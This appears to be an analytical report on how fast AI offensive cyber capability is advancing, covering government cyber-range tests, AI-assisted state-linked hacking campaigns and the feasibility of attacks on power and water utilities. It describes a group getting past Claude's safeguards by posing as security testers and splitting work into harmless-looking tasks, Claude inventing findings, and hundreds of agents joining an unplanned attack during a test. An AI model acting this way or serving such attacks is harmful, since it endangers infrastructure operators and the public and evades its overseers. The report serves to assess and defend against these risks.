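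In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A simple model helps to explain how the results could change so quickly. If a model has the same chance p of getting through each step and can't retry, it finishes the whole attack with probability

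p³²

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts. It needs a success rate of about 96% per step to finish 30% of them and about 98% to finish 60%. Real attempts are more complicated because models can retry and some steps are much harder than others, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. With only ten attempts, luck could also explain part of the difference between finishing 3 and finishing 6.

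The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had finished it before. The earlier version got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computing, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Three successes on one small simulation are weak evidence of how the newer version would perform against real plants.

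### How quickly the skill is growing

AISI also tracks progress on a separate set of short tasks, measuring each task by how long it takes an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length the best models could complete at that success rate was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year.

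Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, although AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can't tell whether progress has permanently sped up, because its tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours, are now too easy for the best models.

The human times are also a weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and few people attempted the six longest. But the trend doesn't depend on any one model, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts according to The Decoder, has a similar estimate of 5.7 months. A doubling time of roughly four to six months seems reasonable for hacking tasks that nobody is trying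 to prevent.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences and a route to the goal built in by its designers. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with no built-in route. AISI spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

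Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its three separately administered parts, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The models began with no passwords and only one instruction, which was to gain administrator control of the research part.

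GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%, because a model with a 78% rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

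Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

AISI made the test easier than it intended. A badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they skipped much of the entry stage. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, which may have mattered because the goal was to recover an administrator's password in scrambled form. The software was last updated before September, and the network had no cloud services or real users.

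The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British companies' networks on their own. A small water company with old software and no security staff may well be an easier target than Zero Energy.

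The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might have done better with a bigger budget, better software around them or a human adviser. However, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is closer to how state hackers currently use them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

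OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

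On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at this level, which it had not done with any earlier model.

One piece of evidence was GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies the flaws, their fixes and debugging tools, and that Astra may have seen some of the flaws during training. The score is therefore less impressive than it looks.

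OpenAI shared that worry, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

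Irregular, the security firm that also tested GLM-5.3, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database and a modern phone. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

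The two companies may define "hardened" differently. Even so, one browser and one operating system are far fewer than the "many" systems in OpenAI's first condition, so the classification seems to be partly a precaution. Zero Energy later gave better evidence for the second condition, because its models received only a goal and planned the whole attack themselves.

The public version of Astra is much less useful to an attacker. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with stolen weights could try to train the model to stop refusing.

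### What a network with defenders would change

AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no security team to investigate a warning or disconnect a computer. A model on these ranges can keep trying easily detected attacks until one works. A spy who did that in a telephone company's network might lose access that took a year to gain, and might expose tools in use against other targets.

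The public results give little reason to think that AI has become much better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's separate evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did much better than Sol on complete attacks. If that result holds more widely, AI is improving more slowly at evasion than at complete attacks, and evasion is the skill that matters most to an attacker who wants to stay in an electricity company's network for years.

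Detection only helps if someone acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. At that speed, an attack that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning, and a company whose security staff work only office hours would not find out until Monday.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of a suspected Chinese state operation in which AI did most of the hacking. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got around the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

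Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to start exploiting a flaw. If Claude also saved the operators 80 to 90% of their time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations as before. But the percentages count actions regardless of difficulty, and the decisions left to people were probably among the hardest.

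Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output often exaggerated its findings and sometimes included invented ones. It listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check the results. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for leaving out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware samples, that other defenders would need to check for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders could not test the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% figure. Some also doubted that the attack was as new as Anthropic claimed, because hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it had a commercial interest in the story. But the report also stressed how often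 the model made things up, which a company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to do.

*China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the campaign as an apparent experiment in using AI to support the Ministry of State Security. Uren calls the method "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful", which seems about right.

### Attacks on hundreds of organisations

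The largest known AI-assisted campaign with suspected ties to China came a year later. On 17 October 2026, a group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using Artex, the tool used in the suspected breaches of the FBI and the CIA. Artex connects to a separate AI model, gives it hacking tools, and divides an intrusion among several agents, which are copies of the model that each do part of the work.

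In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike said that about 140 of the attacks had succeeded, including some cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine organisations, so the public evidence that the group broke into many organisations is much stronger than the evidence that it got far into their systems.

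Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. If each command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting a defender, an attack of 1,500 commands has a 78% chance of alerting someone at either speed. But the human needs more than 37 hours to send them and Artex needs one, so defenders have far less time to respond to Artex.

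People still ran the operation described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), which reports that an operator gave instructions in Chinese at important points and that the AI agents used familiar techniques. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied login keys from a file stolen in 2022. Nobody appears to have replaced the keys, so the agents did not need a new flaw to get in.

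The campaign ran mainly on China's DeepSeek. Planning a single intrusion took about 1.4 billion tokens, 19 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy test. That many tokens would cost about $3,200 at the test's average price, and probably much less on DeepSeek. China therefore probably doesn't need stolen American weights for attacks of this sort.

### Quieter uses of AI

Other suspected Chinese groups have used AI in ways that are harder to detect. Google suspects that UNC6508, the group that spied on North American research institutions, ran an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this gave the attackers free computing power and kept their requests away from commercial AI services. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group used Claude, but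 when attackers run a model on the victim's machines, only the victim or its cloud provider is likely to notice, perhaps through an unexpected bill.

In the live intrusion that TrendAI reported, the hacker got in and then used Claude Code to explore the network, steal and guess passwords, move to other machines and create decoy files, according to Infosecurity Magazine. TrendAI attributed the attack to a group called Earth Lamia, but with low confidence. The case is therefore stronger evidence that coding assistants can help an attacker spread through a network than it is of who the attacker was.

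In the AI-run campaign against organisations in Taiwan, several agents researched targets in parallel and divided the work. When one approach failed, another agent could look for more information and devise a different one, while the system kept re-ranking the possible routes. The model is unknown, so it is unclear whether the attackers needed an American one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unplanned attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 test, which is evidence that agents can work together in much larger numbers.

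The Romanian security company Bitdefender reports that a group it calls SilkParasite, which it links to China with medium confidence, spied on Central Asian governments with seven families of remote-access malware. Leftover test code suggests that the group used AI to help write them. Having seven families makes it easier to stay in a network, because defenders who find one may miss the others. AI may therefore help with persistence by doing ordinary programming, even if models themselves are poor at evading detection.

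### Which stages AI has changed

The table separates changes seen in real attacks from abilities shown only in tests. In the Kaspersky case, Chinese-speaking hackers attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand and installed an AI-controlled tool two weeks later.

| Stage | What AI has done in real attacks | What only tests have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Helped one group examine more than 200 organisations in 11 days | No important difference |
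| Entry | Found and exploited weaknesses in many websites at once | Breaking a well-protected browser through flaws that nobody had reported |
| Spread | Took the hackers in Kaspersky's case from installing the tool to controlling administrator accounts in three to four days | Crossing Zero Energy with no human direction |
| Persistence | Set up a way back in within two minutes in Kaspersky's case, and probably helped to write SilkParasite's malware | Neither the tests nor the cases establish that AI can hide for months without human help |
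| Effect | Helped to steal data | Completing an attack on an industrial control system |

The evidence for greater speed is strongest at the spread stage. In several attacks, Storm-0940, another group with suspected links to China, went from choosing a target to gaining powerful cloud accounts in under three hours, according to Microsoft's findings in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Attackers were already fast at the entry stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) describes two groups that exploited a new flaw within 24 hours of its publication in December 2025, and CrowdStrike believes attackers were this fast before frontier AI was used to find flaws. Meyers says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that the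 main danger is existing methods used at greater speed and scale.

AI has probably also made attacks cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, which is less than a security consultant charges for an hour in many countries. But that is the cost of one successful run on a prepared network. No public source gives the full cost of a real campaign, including staff, servers and failed attempts.

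The FBI believes that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use Artex to run complex attacks on several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The best example is a suspected China-based criminal who used it with DeepSeek to steal data from South Korean financial companies. Two of the companies reported breaches affecting about 65,000 people in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that someone, probably the attacker, had typed a personal Telegram name and home city into a Claude session, where CrowdStrike later found them. That was careless, but it doesn't show that the attacker lacked technical skill. A proper test of the FBI's claim would give beginners the same targets with and without AI and compare how far they got.

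China has plenty of skilled hackers, so it would matter little to China if AI gave beginners less help. These hackers gain more from being able to supervise many intrusions at once. Rohit Nambiar of Google says in iTnews that there is no evidence yet of real hacking without human involvement, and the Chinese-linked cases are consistent with that. A campaign against two hundred utilities would still need people to choose targets, supply stolen passwords and decide which access to keep.

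Most of the real attacks described here ended in spying or stolen data. The main exception is an AI-powered hack that disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, as Engadget reports. A series of American outages in November 2026, which affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks, also led to speculation about Artex, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of them to the tool.

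## What a large-scale attack on infrastructure would take

A utility can lose a great deal of data without any customer losing power or water. The phrase "attack on infrastructure" covers four different things:

| What the attacker does | What customers notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spies on a company by copying its information | Nothing | Salt Typhoon in American telephone networks |
| Pre-positions, keeping access that would allow disruption later | Nothing | Volt Typhoon in American utilities |
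| Disrupts office systems (IT) | Sometimes nothing, sometimes a shutdown | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
| Causes physical effects through the computers that run equipment (OT) | Loss of power or water, or damaged equipment | Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 |

Spying and pre-positioning are hard to tell apart because an intruder may do the same things for months in either case. The best clue is what the intruder copies. A spy can use call records, but a plan of how a utility operates its substations is useful mainly to a saboteur.

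### Chinese groups in telephone and utility networks

In late 2024, US officials said that Salt Typhoon, a group they link to China's Ministry of State Security, had broken into nine American telephone companies, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. The group copied records of the calls and texts of more than a million people, obtained recordings of some calls, and reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI later counted at least 200 victims in 80 countries. This was spying, and nobody has reported that the group interrupted telephone service. But the same access might also allow disruption, because an intruder who controls the routers that carry calls could switch them off.

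Volt Typhoon looks much more like pre-positioning. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 US agencies said they had found it in the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, which left little for security software to detect. At one organisation it reached information about connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies did not report that it had shut anything down, damaged equipment or changed a physical process. China denies that the group exists.

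One of its victims was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two small towns. The FBI warned the utility in November 2023, and the industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the intruders had been inside for more than 300 days. They had looked for information about the utility's OT procedures and the layout of its grid. Customers never lost power. Small utilities are evidently targets too, but the case doesn't establish that the intruders could have caused a blackout, because learning where equipment is comes well before being able to control it.

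Dragos thinks the group, which it calls Voltzite, has since gone further. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, told reporters that in 2025 Voltzite got "inside the control loop" at American utilities, according to an article republished by SoylentNews. A control loop consists of the sensors, controllers and machines that keep a quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe, at its intended level. Lee said what the group took was useful only for disruption. Dragos sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in utilities worrying about such intrusions, but his staff also investigate them directly.

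Another group, Sylvanite, breaks in through internet-facing systems and hands the access to Voltzite. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a break-in at an American utility in May 2025. Investigators could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards the OT, because the neighbouring networks kept too few records. Investigators may therefore never learn exactly how far Chinese groups have got.

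The evidence on QTFY, the group in the FBI advisory of August 2026, is easier to misread, because much of it doesn't show that the group got in. The FBI attributes QTFY to a company in Nanjing that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security and with firms that specialise in industrial security. The advisory's timeline has 23 entries, eight of which are marked as unsuccessful attempts to get in, including a scan of an American power company in March 2025. Several others record only that the group used an exploit against a target, not whether it worked. The FBI says only that QTFY "targeted" a US water district in February 2026.

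QTFY's clearest success against an energy network was in Taiwan, where it installed remote-access malware in 2021. In May 2024 it scanned American power and telephone companies and stole data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, but the victims the FBI describes are defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. Press coverage has sometimes confused attempted breaches with successful ones. ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* includes the US Senate among the institutions breached, whereas the FBI says the attempt on the Senate failed.

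The FBI did not state QTFY's motive, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms to Target US Infrastructure* describes espionage as a likely one. The group's scanning system handled over two million tasks on one day in 2024, so China could already search for weak points at that scale before today's AI agents existed.

### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the office network of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipes carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They locked the company's files and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had accessed the OT, but Colonial shut the pipeline because it could not be sure how far they had got. It restarted five days later, after paying $4.4 million. In the meantime thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers bought more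 than they needed.

An attack on office computing, where AI models are strongest, was enough to stop Colonial's fuel deliveries. This weakens the objection that a large attack requires rare knowledge of industrial equipment. However, Colonial's managers, not the attackers, decided to shut the pipeline, and managers who had practised running it without their office systems might have kept it open. A state that wanted to stop fuel on a particular day could not count on a similar shutdown.

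### The blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' controls at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also disabled some of the equipment that lets control rooms operate substations remotely, so the companies had to rely on manual work long after the power returned.

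In December 2016 the hackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could itself send commands to grid equipment. The city lost power equal to about a fifth of its consumption for a little over an hour. No reliable public count of the affected customers exists. Researchers who later examined the malware concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices at the substation, which could have led to physical damage, but had failed because of their own mistakes.

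*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, puts the preparation at 19 months for the first blackout in Ukraine and 31 months for the second. Maschmeyer counts from the earliest known phishing campaign, and investigators who count only the time inside the companies' networks give shorter periods. On either count, a skilled state team spent far longer preparing than the blackouts lasted. The second operation took longer to prepare and used more advanced tools, but caused a shorter blackout.

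Help Net Security reports that the group behind both blackouts, which Dragos calls Electrum, works with a separate group that obtains access for it. Dragos also blames Electrum for attacks on Poland's energy system in December 2025, ten years after the group's first blackout. The attacks cut communications between grid operators and about 30 wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating. One of the world's most experienced teams had reached many sites at once and still failed to cause a blackout.

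### Why physical effects are hard

Cyberattacks with physical consequences remain rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Four difficulties help explain why they are rare.

An attack that works at one water plant may have no effect at another, because equipment differs from site to site. Thousands of companies run similar office software, but two plants may have controllers of different makes and ages, and even identical controllers may do different jobs.

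Attackers also have to understand how the plant physically works. Someone who can open a valve remotely still needs to know what the valve feeds, what happens when it opens, and how long the operators would take to notice. Some of this knowledge is in drawings and manuals, but some is known only to people who work there.

Safety systems and staff limit the damage. In 2017 hackers reached the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They apparently made an error, the system shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. If automatic protection fails, crews may still be able to run pumps or close breakers by hand.

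Finally, attackers can lose their access before they use it. A utility may change a password, replace a router or discover the intrusion, as Littleton did. Losing access matters more for sabotage than for spying, because sabotage requires access on the day of the attack, while data already copied stays with the spy.

Chinese and Russian groups have been working on the second difficulty for years without much help from AI. Dragos says that mapping control loops removes "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. That seems too strong, because safety systems and operating crews can still prevent damage, and attackers can lose their access. But the mapping is a good reason not to treat attackers' ignorance of the process as a lasting defence.

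### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that these difficulties follow from what a covert operation is. The attacker has to make someone else's system behave in a way that its owner does not want, without the owner noticing in time. This sets three goals against one another:

- Speed is how quickly the attacker can prepare and carry out the operation.
- Intensity is how much damage the operation does.
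- Control is how well the attacker can predict the effects, confine them to the target and avoid early discovery.

Improving an attack's speed, damage or control over its effects usually makes at least one of the other two worse. A team that hurries learns less about the target, so it does less damage or causes unintended effects. A more damaging attack needs access to more important systems, which takes longer to get and is easier to discover.

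The blackout that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 was fairly well controlled, but it took a long time to prepare and did modest damage. In 2017, the same hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It did far more damage after less preparation, but it spread to companies around the world, some of them Russian.

Maschmeyer's main evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine, so it is a weaker guide to what another state could do with a better-funded team. A patient attacker can also do the slow preparation before a war begins. If Volt Typhoon has had five years in some networks, the time needed to prepare an attack may no longer protect them. The trade-off would still matter for any target that Beijing had not prepared to attack, and whenever discovery forced its hackers to start again.

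### AI at a Mexican water utility

The best-documented use of AI in an attempt to breach a utility's OT was in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations and the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 files recovered from the campaign, concludes that Claude did most of the technical work.

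The attacker had shown no interest in OT and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, identified its importance and suggested it as a target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

Dragos says that AI made the operational technology (OT) "more visible" to someone already inside the office network and cut days or weeks of human work to a few hours. It also says that current models provide no new OT-specific capabilities and that it has not seen adversaries use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. These claims are fairly modest, even though Dragos would profit from more frightening ones.

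However, the case provides little evidence about the newest models. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). That model dates from April 2025, and the campaign ended before Mythos Preview appeared. The attacker was also not an expert on water systems. A Volt Typhoon operator with a newer model would have a large advantage over this attacker from the start.

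### Which trade-offs AI could relax

AI has already made it faster to learn about unfamiliar equipment. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals at length before they could target it. Specialists in the same article say that AI reduces the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses but has not fundamentally changed how hackers get in.

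In August 2026 the NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated code against industrial controllers made by Siemens. The activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. This is good evidence that AI is helping attackers prepare, but not yet evidence that it helps them cause outages.

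Stolen engineering documents could make this help more useful. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control technology to water utilities. In SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said that a model without safeguards could use such documents to write tools for one manufacturer's equipment. A human engineer could do the same, but a model could read the files for hundreds of customers in the time an engineer would need for a few.

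The security company Frenos tested how well ten models could use information about an industrial system to plan how an attacker could reach a given objective in it. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, across 2,520 attempts, three models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%, so the top three must have been closed models.

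If that gap holds for real targets, stealing a closed model would make a Chinese planner about two and a half times as likely to get a workable plan, which is some of the best evidence that premise 2 matters for infrastructure. But three other models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9 to 31.9% of the time. Frenos did not name any of the ten models, so outsiders can't tell whether those three were less able or refused more often. Frenos also tested plans rather than attacks, and a plan that looks workable may fail at a real plant, as the attackers found near Kyiv.

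AI helps least with control. A model with access to every manual can still lack facts about a particular plant, such as that its operators replaced a faulty valve and never updated the drawing. An attacker who wants to check such details has to build a copy of the equipment or experiment on the real plant, and those experiments can reveal the attacker. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attempt might stop one. An AI agent that probed too much could cause a small outage and lose access that the attacker wanted to use later.

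Specialists disagree about how much AI would help an attacker stay hidden. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas argues AI could map industrial networks quietly because it "doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin says agents can already analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alarms. However, in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Patience should help an attacker who knows how to avoid notice, but it can't make up for not knowing which actions a particular utility monitors.

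In Maschmeyer's terms, AI therefore improves speed a lot and might improve intensity by letting more attacks happen at once. So far there is little sign that it improves control.

### One utility or a hundred

The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether attackers can target many systems. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states that hackers targeted in July. Officials suspect a link to Iran, not China. It is unclear whether AI played a part in the July attacks, since the warning about AI-generated code came in August.

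According to CISA, the hackers locked operators out of industrial controllers, and some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run equipment by hand for a sustained period. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the authority in Clayton County, Georgia, which serves 300,000 customers, lost water pressure but restored service within hours. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The hackers needed little skill to reach many utilities because the controllers were directly on the internet, often with no password. The attacks were as widespread as premise 3 requires, but their effects were too small and too brief.

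An invented example helps to explain how AI might change the result. Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps at each utility: enter the office network, cross into the OT, learn the process, and cause an outage that safety systems and crews can't quickly reverse. A human team that spends a year on one utility might have an 80% chance at each step, or 41% overall (0.8⁴). AI agents that attack 100 utilities might have chances of 80%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The expected number of serious outages is then

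100 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 2

Doubling the agents' chance of learning the process would raise the expected number of utilities with serious outages to about four. Even if better models made the first three steps certain, the last step would limit that number to 20. But serious outages at 20 utilities on one day would be a large-scale attack by any reasonable definition, especially if some were electricity companies. The difficulty of causing physical effects therefore makes premise 3 less likely, but doesn't make it false.

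| Part of the attack | Does it scale with more AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Scanning networks and trying known weaknesses | Yes, and hackers could already do this without frontier AI |
| Reading documents and stolen data | Yes, if the attacker can get them |
| Writing tools for different equipment | Partly, because someone still has to test them |
| Understanding how each plant really behaves | Partly, where plants use the same supplier and design |
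| Defeating safety systems and repair crews | No evidence that it does |
| Keeping the whole operation secret | No, it gets harder with every extra target |

The more utilities an attacker breaks into, the harder it is to stay hidden. If each utility has a 2% chance per month of discovering the intruder, an attacker inside one utility has a 78% chance of staying hidden for a year. An attacker inside 100 has only a 13% chance of going unnoticed at all of them for the first month. One discovery might not ruin the plan, because defenders may not connect it with the other 99 intrusions. But if the agents use the same tools everywhere, a utility that investigates its own intrusion can tell the others what to look for. The attacker could avoid this by using different tools at each site, which AI may make easier, or by breaking in shortly before the attack, though that would leave little time to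 learn the process at each site.

Shared suppliers can also make a widespread attack more likely to succeed. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that similar network set-ups, installed by outside companies, may let attackers repeat a success at one customer after another. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working at each of 100 utilities. If the utilities are all different, the chance that it works at more than half of them is practically zero. If they all have the same set-up, that chance could be close to 20%, because the attack would work at nearly all of them or almost none. An attacker seeking a large effect should therefore prefer one widely used supplier to 100 unrelated plants, and AI's ability to study a single design in depth would help.

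### Why simultaneous failures do more harm

The Telegraph reported in August 2026 that Iran-backed hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days, according to Sabin's article on that summer's attacks. The rest of the country's power supply was unaffected. Grid operators keep spare generating capacity so they can lose a large plant without cutting off customers. The public might not notice twenty such shutdowns spread over five years, but if they all happened at once, the lost output could exceed the spare capacity and force operators to cut power to whole regions.

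Outages also last longer when many utilities fail at once, because some must wait for a repair team. Suppose 100 utilities each need a specialist team for two days, and the country has ten teams. If the outages are spread out over a year so that a team is always free, each one lasts two days. If they all begin on the same morning, the last ten utilities are out for 20 days and the average outage lasts 11, which adds up to 1,100 days of outage instead of 200.

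Manual operation would help during some of the wait, but probably not all of it. In *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the blog The IT Nerd (2026) describes an industry coalition's report, which cites a SANS Institute survey where only 15% of organisations said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. In the example above, 90 of the 100 utilities would still be waiting at that point. Some of the other 85% of organisations could keep a reduced service going. The coalition represents companies that sell OT security, so it has a reason to choose alarming numbers.

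Failures can also make one another worse. Water pumps and telephone masts need electricity, and repair crews need telephones and fuel. A failure at one power company can spread because neighbouring lines take on the load and may overload in turn. In August 2003, a fault in Ohio, made worse by a software failure that hid it from operators, grew into a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No attack was involved, and most customers had power again within two days.

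### What a large blackout might cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *Business Blackout*, a report that the insurance market Lloyd's published with the University of Cambridge in July 2015. In its scenario, malware spreads through the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States and stays hidden until the attackers activate it. It then physically damages 50 generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power. Some areas get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. Lloyd's put the total cost to the American economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario.

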